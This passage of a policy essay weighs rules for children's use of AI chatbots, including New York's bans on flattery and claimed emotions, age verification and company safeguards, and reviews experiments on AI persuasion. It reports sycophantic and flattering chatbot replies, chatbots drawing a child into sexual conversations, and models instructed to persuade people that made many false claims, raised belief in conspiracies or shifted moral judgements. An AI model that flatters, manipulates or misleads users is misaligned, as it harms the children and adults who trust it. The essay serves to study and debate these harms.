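The penalties a company faces would still depend on how many users it has. At one prohibited reply per million conversations, a company whose chatbot has a million conversations a day in New York would face penalties of up to $25,000 a day if courts counted every such reply as a violation. A company whose app has 1,000 conversations a day would seldom face any. A prohibited reply from the smaller company is just as illegal, but the attorney general is much less likely to hear about it.

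### Three replies to a lonely 13-year-old

Suppose a 13-year-old tells a chatbot one evening that her whole class is at a party and nobody invited her.

A warm reply might be, "Being left out hurts, and it doesn't mean there's anything wrong with you. Is there someone at home you could tell about tonight?" This is probably legal, because the chatbot claims no feelings of its own and points her towards other people. The remark about hurt feelings is a fairly direct response to her news, though a strict reader could object that she never mentioned being hurt. It would be less clearly legal for the chatbot to open the next evening by asking whether she felt any better, because it would be raising her emotions unprompted and using personal information from a previous session.

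A flattering reply might be, "You're the most interesting person in that class, and they're too shallow to see it." The chatbot has never met her classmates, so it has no basis for either claim. The reply breaks the rule against flattery and probably the one against personal opinions. It may encourage her to give up on the classmates she wants as friends.

A third chatbot might answer, "I've missed you all day! Stay and talk to me, I get lonely too." This answer claims human emotions for the chatbot, implies a personal relationship and makes an emotional appeal, so a court could find it illegal without deciding what flattery means.

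### Whether flattery is too vague to ban

In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance. Gluck calls the prohibitions "broadly worded and somewhat undefined" and says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness in conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. In *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, Brinsa (2026) cites the Forum's example of a chatbot that says, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," which could be encouragement or flattery.

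That sentence may be an easier case than it looks, because it claims pride, and the law forbids chatbots from claiming human emotions. "That took courage" is a harder case because it claims no feeling, and whether it is flattery depends on whether telling the chatbot took courage.

Industry groups raised similar objections before Hochul signed. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked for a veto and warned of a chilling effect on AI that benefits young people. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from a New York employers' group about an earlier draft, gives the example of a tutor that tells a pupil, "I think you did a great job on that answer." Legislators later dropped a ban on words such as "I" and "me", which the Council had criticized, but kept the ban on personal opinions. They also prohibited features that produce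 such output "at any point" in an interaction, so one stray sentence might break the law. An operator could argue that a stray sentence isn't a design feature, but a cautious company may not want to test that in court and could instead remove all praise or shut children out.

The best reply is that flattery can be tested. An examiner can give a chatbot a good essay and a bad one, each supposedly by the same 13-year-old, and compare the praise. The examiner can also describe a quarrel between two girls twice, once from each girl's side. A system that praises both essays equally and tells both girls they were right is flattering them. Claypool points out that OpenAI has admitted it failed to evaluate recent models for sycophancy, and that it adjusted later versions to reduce it. A company that can reduce sycophancy would struggle to argue that nobody knows what the word means.

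But such tests reveal a habit over many conversations, and New York's law may punish a single reply. Public Citizen's model law has a narrower definition, which prohibits praise that a reasonable user would consider excessive and "designed to foster emotional attachment or otherwise gain advantage", but allows "generic encouragement". New York's attorney general could adopt something similar by regulation. Without that, Gluck's objection is strong against the rules on flattery and opinions. It is weak against the rule on claimed emotions, because anyone can see whether a chatbot has told a child that it missed her.

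### Whether a chatbot can be warm without building attachment

A chatbot can be warm about a child's troubles without making any claims about itself, such as that it loves the child, but the child may become attached anyway. Claypool recalls that people felt a personal connection even with ELIZA, a simple scripted chatbot of the 1960s. In a more recent study of adults, 15-minute conversations with an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness by making people feel heard and understood. Feeling heard may be what makes a lonely child come back. Researchers have compared a relational style with a plainer one among adolescents, but preferring one style doesn't show that they became attached.

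So a ban on particular features can remove dishonest causes of attachment without removing attachment itself. That would satisfy someone who objects mainly to deception, because a child who grows fond of a chatbot that has never pretended to be her friend hasn't been lied to. The psychiatrists would still object, since they think the bond itself does the damage. Their demand for a ban on companion products fits that belief better, but such a ban is hard to apply to ChatGPT, which a child can turn into a confidant whatever its designers intended.

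A rule that makes chatbots colder also has a downside for children in distress. In a survey of about 1,000 college-aged users of the chatbot Replika, 3 percent credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts. These 30 self-reports are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume a colder system is always safer.

The memory rule may be the most dangerous part. Brinsa repeats the Forum's example of a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use her earlier message to warn her. The same problem arises if a boy mentions self-harm on Monday and asks about medicine doses on Wednesday. The psychiatrists' demands also conflict, since they want operators to detect emotional dependency but switch off long-term memory by default. An exception for safety warnings would fix much of this, but the law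 contains none.

New York's 2025 law on AI companions remains in force. It requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thinking and direct users to crisis services, according to the New York State Senate. But it defines a companion partly by its memory of earlier conversations and its unprompted emotional questions, and the new law restricts both for minors. An operator that removed both from its children's version might argue that the product was no longer a companion, so the duty to detect suicidal thinking no longer applied. The new law forbids chatbots from promoting suicide but doesn't require them to direct a suicidal child to help.

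Children who are already attached could also suffer when the features are removed. When Replika removed intimate chat, users called their companions "cold" and "lobotomized", and some posted suicide helpline numbers for one another. Claypool therefore advises lawmakers to let companies wind down existing use slowly while admitting no new child users. New York gave operators 65 days between the law's signing and its enforcement, and made no separate arrangement for children who already rely on a companion.

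## The case for restraint, parental choice and company safeguards

Opponents of chatbot laws make several independent arguments, and few claim that every product is safe for every child. Some think the bills copy rules that already failed on social media. Others fear that the laws will lead companies to store children's private conversations and adults' identity documents. Start-ups worry about cost, and some researchers doubt that there has ever been good evidence for fears about technology and the young.

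### Rules borrowed from social media

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case against the current bills. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are reusing age checks, bans and time limits that did little to make social media safer. Children get round a time limit by opening a second account or borrowing a parent's. A duty to protect minors from "harm" is so vague that companies may block useful material about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. The first version of one Senate bill on AI companions also defined them so loosely that it would have covered Apple's Siri.

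ITIF still wants some regulation. Ambrose writes that recent events, including child suicides, "establish a clear need" for it. ITIF supports tools for parents, labels on paid content, more research, and rules requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. It also approves of California's requirement that operators of companion chatbots report each year how many of these referrals they make. That is a modest form of external scrutiny, so ITIF and those who argue for scrutiny because of the systems' scale disagree mainly about how much is justified, and when.

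When ITIF (2026) announced the report, it called for safeguards that "address documented harms". But outsiders can hardly document a pattern that only the operator can see, so applying ITIF's test strictly would leave the least visible harms unregulated.

Ambrose is least convincing on sycophancy. The report cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad, and treats this as a reason not to ban flattery. Critics worry about flattery because people like it. *AB 2023* (2026), a chatbot bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes Stanford experiments in which a single sycophantic conversation left adult participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Ambrose also points out that only 9 percent of Claude's answers were sycophantic in Anthropic's research. At that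 rate, a child who got ten answers a day would receive about one flattering answer.

### Doubts about the evidence

Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at the University of Oxford, has long argued that fears about young people and screens go beyond what the data support. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being.

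Przybylski has since applied the argument to AI. In *From social media to artificial intelligence* (2025), Mansfield, Przybylski and colleagues warned that research on AI could repeat the mistakes of research on social media, which often treated the technology as a single cause and neglected how differently young people use it. They don't claim that chatbots are safe, but they want studies that can separate cause from effect and don't start by assuming AI is a problem.

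The 0.4 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose technology use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about 0.06 standard deviations lower on well-being. By Rose's reasoning, a shift that small could matter across ten million children if technology caused it, but survey correlations can't establish that it did. Findings about social media also can't establish how children are affected by software that answers them and remembers what they said, and there is still little causal evidence on chatbots themselves.

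Ambrose argues that legislators who act without good data may destroy benefits they haven't measured. This is a good argument against a ban, but a much weaker one against making companies disclose what they know, since disclosure would produce some of the missing data while leaving children free to use the product.

### The CHATBOT Act and one model of parenting

In April 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a bill that would put parents in charge of their children's use of AI chatbots. Under the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act*, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account that a parent controls. A company would have to notify a teenager's parent and get verifiable consent before opening an account. According to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), teenagers could go without a family account, but their settings would then stay at the most protective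 level.

eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls* lists what a parent could do with a family account. It includes limiting time and memory, switching off rewards and notifications, blocking payments, and reading a full record of the child's conversations. Companies couldn't use minors' personal data to target advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general would enforce the rules.

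The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) objects that Congress would settle a question on which families reasonably differ. Some parents supervise closely and others set a few general rules, but the bill would require every company to build the same monitoring system and offer it to parents of 8-year-olds and 17-year-olds alike.

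The consent rule extends a much older law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires a parent's permission before a website collects personal information from a child under 13. EFF objects that a 17-year-old would need permission to ask a chatbot a question, when no law requires it for borrowing a library book or searching Google. Its other main objection is to the conversation records, which hackers, lawyers in civil cases or a hostile relative might want to see. EFF would prefer the FTC to use its existing powers and finish an inquiry into how AI companies test their products and protect minors.

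The claim about one model of parenting is partly overstated, because parents of teenagers could decline the family account or accept it and loosen its settings. Parents of younger children would have no such choice. But EFF's confidence in existing law is hard to reconcile with the number of children under 13 who already use chatbots that officially exclude them.

The privacy objection is stronger. A 15-year-old who wonders whether he is gay may ask a chatbot because he can't ask his father, and a full record of the chat would show his father the question. Ambrose makes the same point, although ITIF generally favours parental controls.

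However, some parents learn too late what a chatbot has been telling their child. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes the case of Juliana Montoya, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in November 2023. Police later examined her phone and found that Character.AI chatbots had drawn her into sexual conversations, some of which she had asked them to stop. Her mother might have stepped in if she had known. An alert about the danger, without a transcript, could also have warned her, and the same kind of alert would expose much less of the 15-year-old's life to his father.

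Parental tools also have a legal advantage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalls that when American courts blocked earlier online child-safety laws on free speech grounds, they counted parental controls as a less restrictive alternative. The CHATBOT Act would make such tools compulsory rather than just encouraging them. It was not yet law in September 2026, when NPR reported that no federal law governed AI systems.

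### The privacy cost of knowing who is a child

A company can't apply a rule for children without some idea of which users are children. It can check everyone's age, or it can treat anyone who hasn't proved otherwise as a child. Either approach also burdens adults, who have to prove their age or be treated as children.

The GUARD Act, another Senate bill, takes the first course and would bar minors from AI companions. The Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objects that the bill as introduced would also have made every adult chatbot user verify their age, and that typing in a date of birth would not have been enough. EFF warns that companies would collect government documents, financial data or biometric identifiers such as face scans, and would have to repeat the checks. Senators later narrowed the bill to companions, but EFF still opposes its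 age checks. New York took the second course, and the SAFE KIDS Act, a Senate bill, would do the same. According to Senator Curtis's office (2026), it would have companies estimate ages and treat unverified users as children.

EFF (2026) argued in a letter about a different bill, the SCREEN Act, that showing identification online is riskier than showing it in a shop or bar. A bouncer looks at a card and hands it back, whereas an online service can copy it into a database and keep it. Chatbots add a further risk because the same company may also hold a record of someone's conversations about drinking or debts. An adult who has to attach a legal name to such a conversation may decide not to have it.

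Software can instead estimate age. According to Ambrose, OpenAI's system uses signals such as how long an account has existed and the times of day its owner is active. Users it classifies as minors get a version of ChatGPT with more filters. Adults it wrongly classifies as minors can send a selfie for a face scan.

Age estimates can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them children, and its software correctly flags 90 percent of the children but also flags 5 percent of the adults. One million children would get the adult version, and 4.5 million adults, a third of everyone flagged, would have to scan their faces or accept the children's version. Adjusting the software to catch more children would also flag more adults.

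Ambrose reports that Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces, has a success rate of 99.3 percent for 13- to 17-year-olds. Yoti usually gives this rate for recognising that a teenager is under 25, which is far easier than telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. The rate also doesn't count the adults whom the software mistakes for children.

Legislators sometimes try to avoid the problem by applying rules only when a company already knows a user's age. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a Hawaii bill that applied its rules for minors only where the operator had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age. Safety campaigners called such wording a loophole. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, complained that even this could push companies into checking ages or collecting too much data. Both objections have force,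 because companies with little duty to find out users' ages can overlook many children, but those with a strong duty will gather more data about everyone.

ITIF proposes a "child flag". A parent would enter a child's age once, when setting up a phone or tablet, and the device would signal to apps and websites that its user is underage. Adults would not have to prove their age. But the flag would be optional, and it would not help a child who uses a friend's phone or whose parents never switch it on. Parents who don't know that their teenager uses chatbots may see no need to switch it on.

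### What compliance costs a small company

American Innovators Network, a start-up group, told Californian legislators that AB 2023, a bill on companion chatbots, would impose disproportionate costs on small companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in April 2026 that the bill required a risk assessment, parental controls, yearly tests of the interface, a public system for reporting incidents, and annual independent audits. Much of that work costs about the same for 1,000 children as for ten million, so the start-ups' objection holds even if the harms are real. A wider coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce also wanted the bill changed, calling it overly prescriptive.

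Differing state laws add to companies' legal costs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. A company of six people can't employ a team to follow them, as Google can. If small firms stop making products for children, more children will use the same few systems, which would make correlated errors worse.

But this argument supports lighter duties on small companies, or one national standard. It doesn't justify exempting an operator with ten million child users from an audit. It is also a weak objection to a rule that costs little to follow, such as a ban on telling children that a chatbot loves them.

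### Benefits that restrictions could forfeit

The best evidence that children benefit from AI comes from randomised trials of tutoring. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with a Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and the company equates it with more than a year of typical progress. The strongest pupils gained most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and the rest.

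A trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools was less encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found that Khan Academy's lessons produced similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor, which pupils seldom used. Results seem to depend heavily on how a teacher uses the software, so a law banning AI tutors could deprive some classes of a large gain and make almost no difference to others.

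Rules against AI systems claiming to have feelings would put few of the benefits of these systems at risk, because an AI tutor can explain fractions without saying it is lonely. Broad definitions and strict age checks are a bigger threat because they could keep useful tutors out of classrooms.

Ambrose also expects bans to cut young people off from support that is available at any hour, and points out that more than 122 million Americans live with a shortage of mental-health professionals. Brookings' *How should we approach chatbots' mental health and privacy concerns* cites a survey in which 13.1 percent of American adolescents and young adults had used generative AI for mental-health advice. The survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, and about 93 percent of those who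 had sought advice called it somewhat or very helpful.

The survey had no comparison group, and people can find advice helpful without getting better. It also did not look separately at isolated teenagers, who are central to the argument. The study in which a companion briefly relieved loneliness involved adults. So the benefit to a lonely 14-year-old is plausible but unmeasured, much like the harm. A teenager with nobody else to talk to may have the most to gain from a chatbot and also be the most likely to become dependent on one.

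### What companies have done without a specific law

Several companies have added protections that no statute specified. OpenAI told Axios that its age prediction was at an early stage, and by August 2026 Ambrose was describing it as part of ChatGPT. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set quiet hours and switch off memory. The teenager has to agree to the link and can later undo it, but the parent gets a notice if they do. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave.

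Meta bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to Ambrose. Character.AI has gone furthest by ending open-ended chat for minors, and it uses age assurance to identify them. By giving up part of its product, the company has done more than many bills would require.

Companies can act faster than legislatures, as these measures show, but outsiders have little evidence of how well the measures work. Ambrose gives an accuracy rate for Yoti's face scans but none for OpenAI's age predictions. OpenAI reports large improvements in how ChatGPT handles distress, but it measured them using its own definitions and graders. Parents can't tell from Character.AI's announcement how many 15-year-olds still use open-ended chat by passing as adults. Companies can also drop safeguards they adopted voluntarily, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’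 Coming Age-Verification Headache* says that firms like OpenAI "cycle between safety promises and feature rollbacks".

The companies' safeguards may also not have been entirely voluntary. Character.AI made its changes after families had sued it, and it settled several of those cases in January 2026, including the Montoyas'. OpenAI released its parental controls about a month after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. The FTC opened its inquiry between that lawsuit and the release. NPR counts at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots. The timing is a reason to doubt that companies would have done as much if nobody could sue them, though it doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused the changes.

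### Who writes the rules

The main objection to relying on companies is that they judge their own products and help write the laws about them. NPR found that the technology industry had heavy input into many state chatbot bills, and some that became law in 2026 exempt the majority of the most popular chatbots.

Transformer compared bills in six states that closely resembled an Oregon law but were less strict with companies. Five excluded chatbots built into another service, which could exempt Meta's assistant in Instagram. The bills also limited who could sue, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the state attorney general, whose office may lack the staff for it. If lawsuits prompted some of the companies' own safeguards, limiting who can sue could weaken those safeguards too.

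Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to Hawaii's text at a hearing. The company didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role. Chamber of Progress's Koustubh Bagchi said he had seen no model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, its proposals for federal law, Google asks for statements that chatbots aren't sentient, a ban on game-like rewards, and procedures for conversations about self-harm. Campaigners want much of that too, but these duties would protect few children if the chatbots they use most are exempt.

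Lobbying is legal, campaigners do it too, and companies know things about their products that legislators need to hear. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes groups on several sides competing to shape two Californian bills. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the milder one and vetoed the other, which would have kept minors away from companions capable of certain harmful behaviour.

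Large companies don't always resist outside checks, either. OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, to propose a Californian ballot measure on chatbots. They paused it after other child-safety groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. OpenAI later backed Adam's Law, which requires independent audits. Its support weakens the claim that a developer of its size can't operate under such audits. It doesn't prove that the audits will be demanding, because a large company may find them less burdensome than a ban and may handle them more easily than a smaller rival would.

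## Whether AI systems can change what children believe

The argument that AI systems need outside scrutiny because so many children use them assumes that these systems can shift children's beliefs, at least slightly. Supporters of restraint want evidence of that first. Some evidence exists for school subjects, since pupils in Sierra Leone learned more mathematics when their lessons included a Gemini tutor. The disagreement is about subjects on which a chatbot could mislead children or win them over to one side, such as politics, health, and morality. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on these subjects with tens of thousands of adults but almost no children.

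### Political persuasion among adults

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. In the average condition, their opinions ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

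GPT-4o changed people's views 41 percent more through conversation than through a 200-word message, and the newer GPT-4.5 changed them 52 percent more. If the same holds for children, a chatbot could sway them more than a web page on the same subject.

People hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies, and chatbots changed their views of candidates less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025) had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, 2025) report that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. That is roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections.

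David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", but it persisted for many participants a month later. The team also ran the experiment in Canada and Poland, where about 1 in 10 voters said the conversation had persuaded them to support the chatbot's candidate, according to The Spokesman-Review, compared with 1 in 25 in the United States.

### AI systems against human persuaders

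A persuasive chatbot would be less worrying if any motivated stranger were equally persuasive. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, tested this with a ten-question quiz and 1,242 Americans. Some took the quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. The best quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

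Quiz takers gave the answer their partner argued for 67.5 percent of the time when the partner was Claude and 59.9 percent when it was a human. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 percent for Claude and 35.4 percent for humans. Claude's lead shrank by about one percentage point with each question, perhaps because quiz takers noticed that it sometimes misled them.

The most worrying result for children may be that people who took the quiz with Claude were more confident than people who took it alone, but no more accurate on average. People who worked alone got 70.2 percent of the answers right. People who worked with Claude got 82.4 percent right when it was helping and 55.1 percent right when it was misleading them, or about 69 percent overall. They rated their confidence at 78.9 out of 100, compared with 66.5 for people who worked alone. Some of that extra confidence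 may have come from the requirement that quiz takers with a partner spend at least two minutes on each question.

The human persuaders in that study were ordinary online workers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, instead recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They let the debaters choose the policy issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The audience across four experiments was 6,923 people. The table gives the average shift in opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with the effect of a non-political chat.

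| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, and typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight hours with a tool built on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 points |
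| AI held to human speed and message length | None | About 10 points |
| AI without those limits | None | About 14 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders did better than the average AI. The AI systems did better because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

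In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. AI persuasion can therefore change what adults do as well as what they say, at least when the stakes are small and they can act straight away.

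### Facts, errors and personal details

The AI systems persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, or what looked like facts. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to a person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and so did "deep canvassing", in which the persuader draws out the other person's experiences.

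The extra facts were often wrong. Across all the conversations, 81 percent of the models' checkable claims were accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate.

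When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing, so falsehood didn't seem to be what persuaded people. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. Accurate claims can also mislead by omission, as Rand points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

Adults were bad at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. Their answers were almost unrelated to the share of false claims they had read (a correlation of 0.05).

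These results weaken the case for banning particular features. New York's law forbids chatbots from offering children personal opinions or making emotional appeals. A chatbot that did neither could still give a child 20 one-sided facts about immigration, which is the most effective method of persuasion in adults. The law would do more against a chatbot that exploits a child's affection. These experiments didn't test that, because the participants had no prior relationship with the chatbot.

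Personal details mattered less in AI persuasion than many people feared. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes an often-cited debate experiment by Francesco Salvi and others with 820 participants. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about a person, such as their age, its odds of changing that person's mind were 81.7 percent higher than a human opponent's. Odds differ from probability, so if human opponents persuaded 30 percent of people, GPT-4 would have persuaded about 44 percent.

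That comparison was between a person and an AI that had personal details, so by itself it doesn't show how much the details helped. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with and without personal details and found that the details produced an average gain of only 0.43 points. Evidence from single conversations therefore gives weak support to Vosloo and Aptel's worry about replies tailored to a child's age and gender. Nobody has run the same comparison with a chatbot that remembers the private things a child has told it over a year.

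Training made more difference. Burtell and Woodside had imagined a system that drafts many replies and sends the most persuasive one. The researchers built such a system for the 2025 experiments, using a second model to predict which of at least 12 drafts would change the person's mind most. This system raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A company can therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a giant model or user base.

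### Conspiracy theories and moral judgements

The same AI system can push people towards true or false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. With its safeguards disabled, the model was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it.

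Chatbots may shift moral judgements too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rated how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to move their ratings. It argued that acts they had rated below five were worse than they thought, and that acts they had rated above five were not so bad.

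Low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8. The changes during those two weeks were not statistically significant, although the study's abstract describes the effect as growing.

The design may also have a flaw, because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. Their comparison with a neutral chatbot isn't enough to rule it out, because the average rating in that condition started near the middle and had little room to drift. With so few participants, the study is more a reason to run a larger one than a measure of how far a chatbot can change someone's moral views.

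### Why the effects may shrink in ordinary life

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Outside an experiment, people must first choose to have the conversation. If a chatbot shifts the views of everyone who discusses a subject with it by 10 points, but only one user in 50 does so, the average shift across all users is a fifth of a point. Conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to reproduce when people aren't paid to take part.

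The effects also fade. The same team contacted its participants 5 to 10 months later, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate follow-up about four and a half months later, participants who had talked with an AI about Save the Children were no more generous than people who had not.

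Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to change anyone's mind, and their stated opinions may instead shift towards the user's. In an experiment reported in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), standard conversations barely changed people's opinions, while the model's stated position moved 1.2 points towards the person's on a five-point scale. A sycophantic chatbot may be more likely to strengthen a teenager's existing belief than to give her a new one. That can still do harm if she believes that she is too fat or that her classmates hate her.

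Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italian adults talk with an AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. Most people's convictions stayed fairly steady, but those who already trusted AI more reported more change. The software offered participants ready-made ways to challenge the AI, such as asking whether it was sure, which may have made them harder to persuade than ordinary users.

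Knowing that they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to protect people from persuasion. In the quiz experiment, 91 percent of Claude's partners believed they were talking with an AI, and Claude still persuaded its partners more often than human persuaders did. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments even knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). A label telling children that they are talking to a machine is honest and inexpensive, but these results give little reason to expect that it would make them harder to persuade.

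### Children beside robots that give wrong answers

The best-known experiment on children used robots, years before modern chatbots existed. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted a test that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised in 1951. A participant sees a line and says aloud which of three other lines has the same length. The answer is obvious, but several other people answer first, and on two-thirds of the questions the experimenter has told them all to give the same wrong answer. In Asch's original study, participants went along with the group on about a third of those questions.

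Vollmer and colleagues first tested 60 adults. Twenty answered alone, 20 sat with three people who were secretly working with the researchers, and 20 sat with three humanoid robots, each 58 centimetres tall. Everyone answered 18 questions, and the companions gave wrong answers to 12 of them. On those 12, the adults who sat with people made more mistakes than those who answered alone. The adults who sat with robots did about as well as those who answered alone.

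The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school in the Plymouth area, 21 of them alone and 22 beside the robots. On the 12 questions that the robots got wrong, the children beside the robots were less accurate than those alone. On the other six, the two groups did equally well, so the robots hadn't simply distracted the children.

The 74 percent figure often quoted in reports of this study is the share of the children's wrong answers on those 12 questions that matched the robots' wrong answer. It is not the share of children who conformed, or how often children followed the robots.

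The published statistics show that the children repeated the robots' wrong answer in 48 of 264 answers (22 children answering 12 questions each), or about 18 percent of the time. The figure of 48 comes from the researchers' test of whether the children's mistakes matched the robots' more often than chance. The test gave a value of 14.785, which is the result for 48 matches in 65 mistakes. Each question had two wrong lines to choose from, so about half of all mistakes would match the robots by chance. Some of the 48 mistakes would probably have happened without any robots. The same calculation for adults sitting with people gives 29 of 240 answers, or about 12 percent.

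The experiment by Vollmer and colleagues shows that some children will give a false answer aloud because robots gave it first, but not that the children believed it. Asch found that people conformed much less when they wrote their answers privately, and Vollmer and colleagues did not test private answers. The children may also have been deferring to the adult who had brought the robots. The experiment had no comparison group of children sitting with other children, so it can't show whether the robots had more influence than classmates would have had.

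A later study suggests that classmates influence children more than a robot does. In *Who will you imitate?* (Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues, 2025), 72 Italian pupils aged 9 to 14 played a miming game in groups of four, led by the same model of robot. Some of its gestures were odd, such as tilting like a glider for "fly", when most children flapped their arms. The pupils tended to ignore the odd gestures and copy one another. They followed the robot more often when the child who usually moved first followed it.

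These pupils were older than Vollmer's, and they had been learning to program the robot, which may have made it less impressive to them. Going along with a silly gesture also differs from accepting a factual claim. Still, the study is a reason not to describe children as generally obedient to machines.

In *My Doll Says It's OK* (2018), Randi Williams and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a talking doll could sway young children's judgements of misdeeds.

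### Which machines children trust

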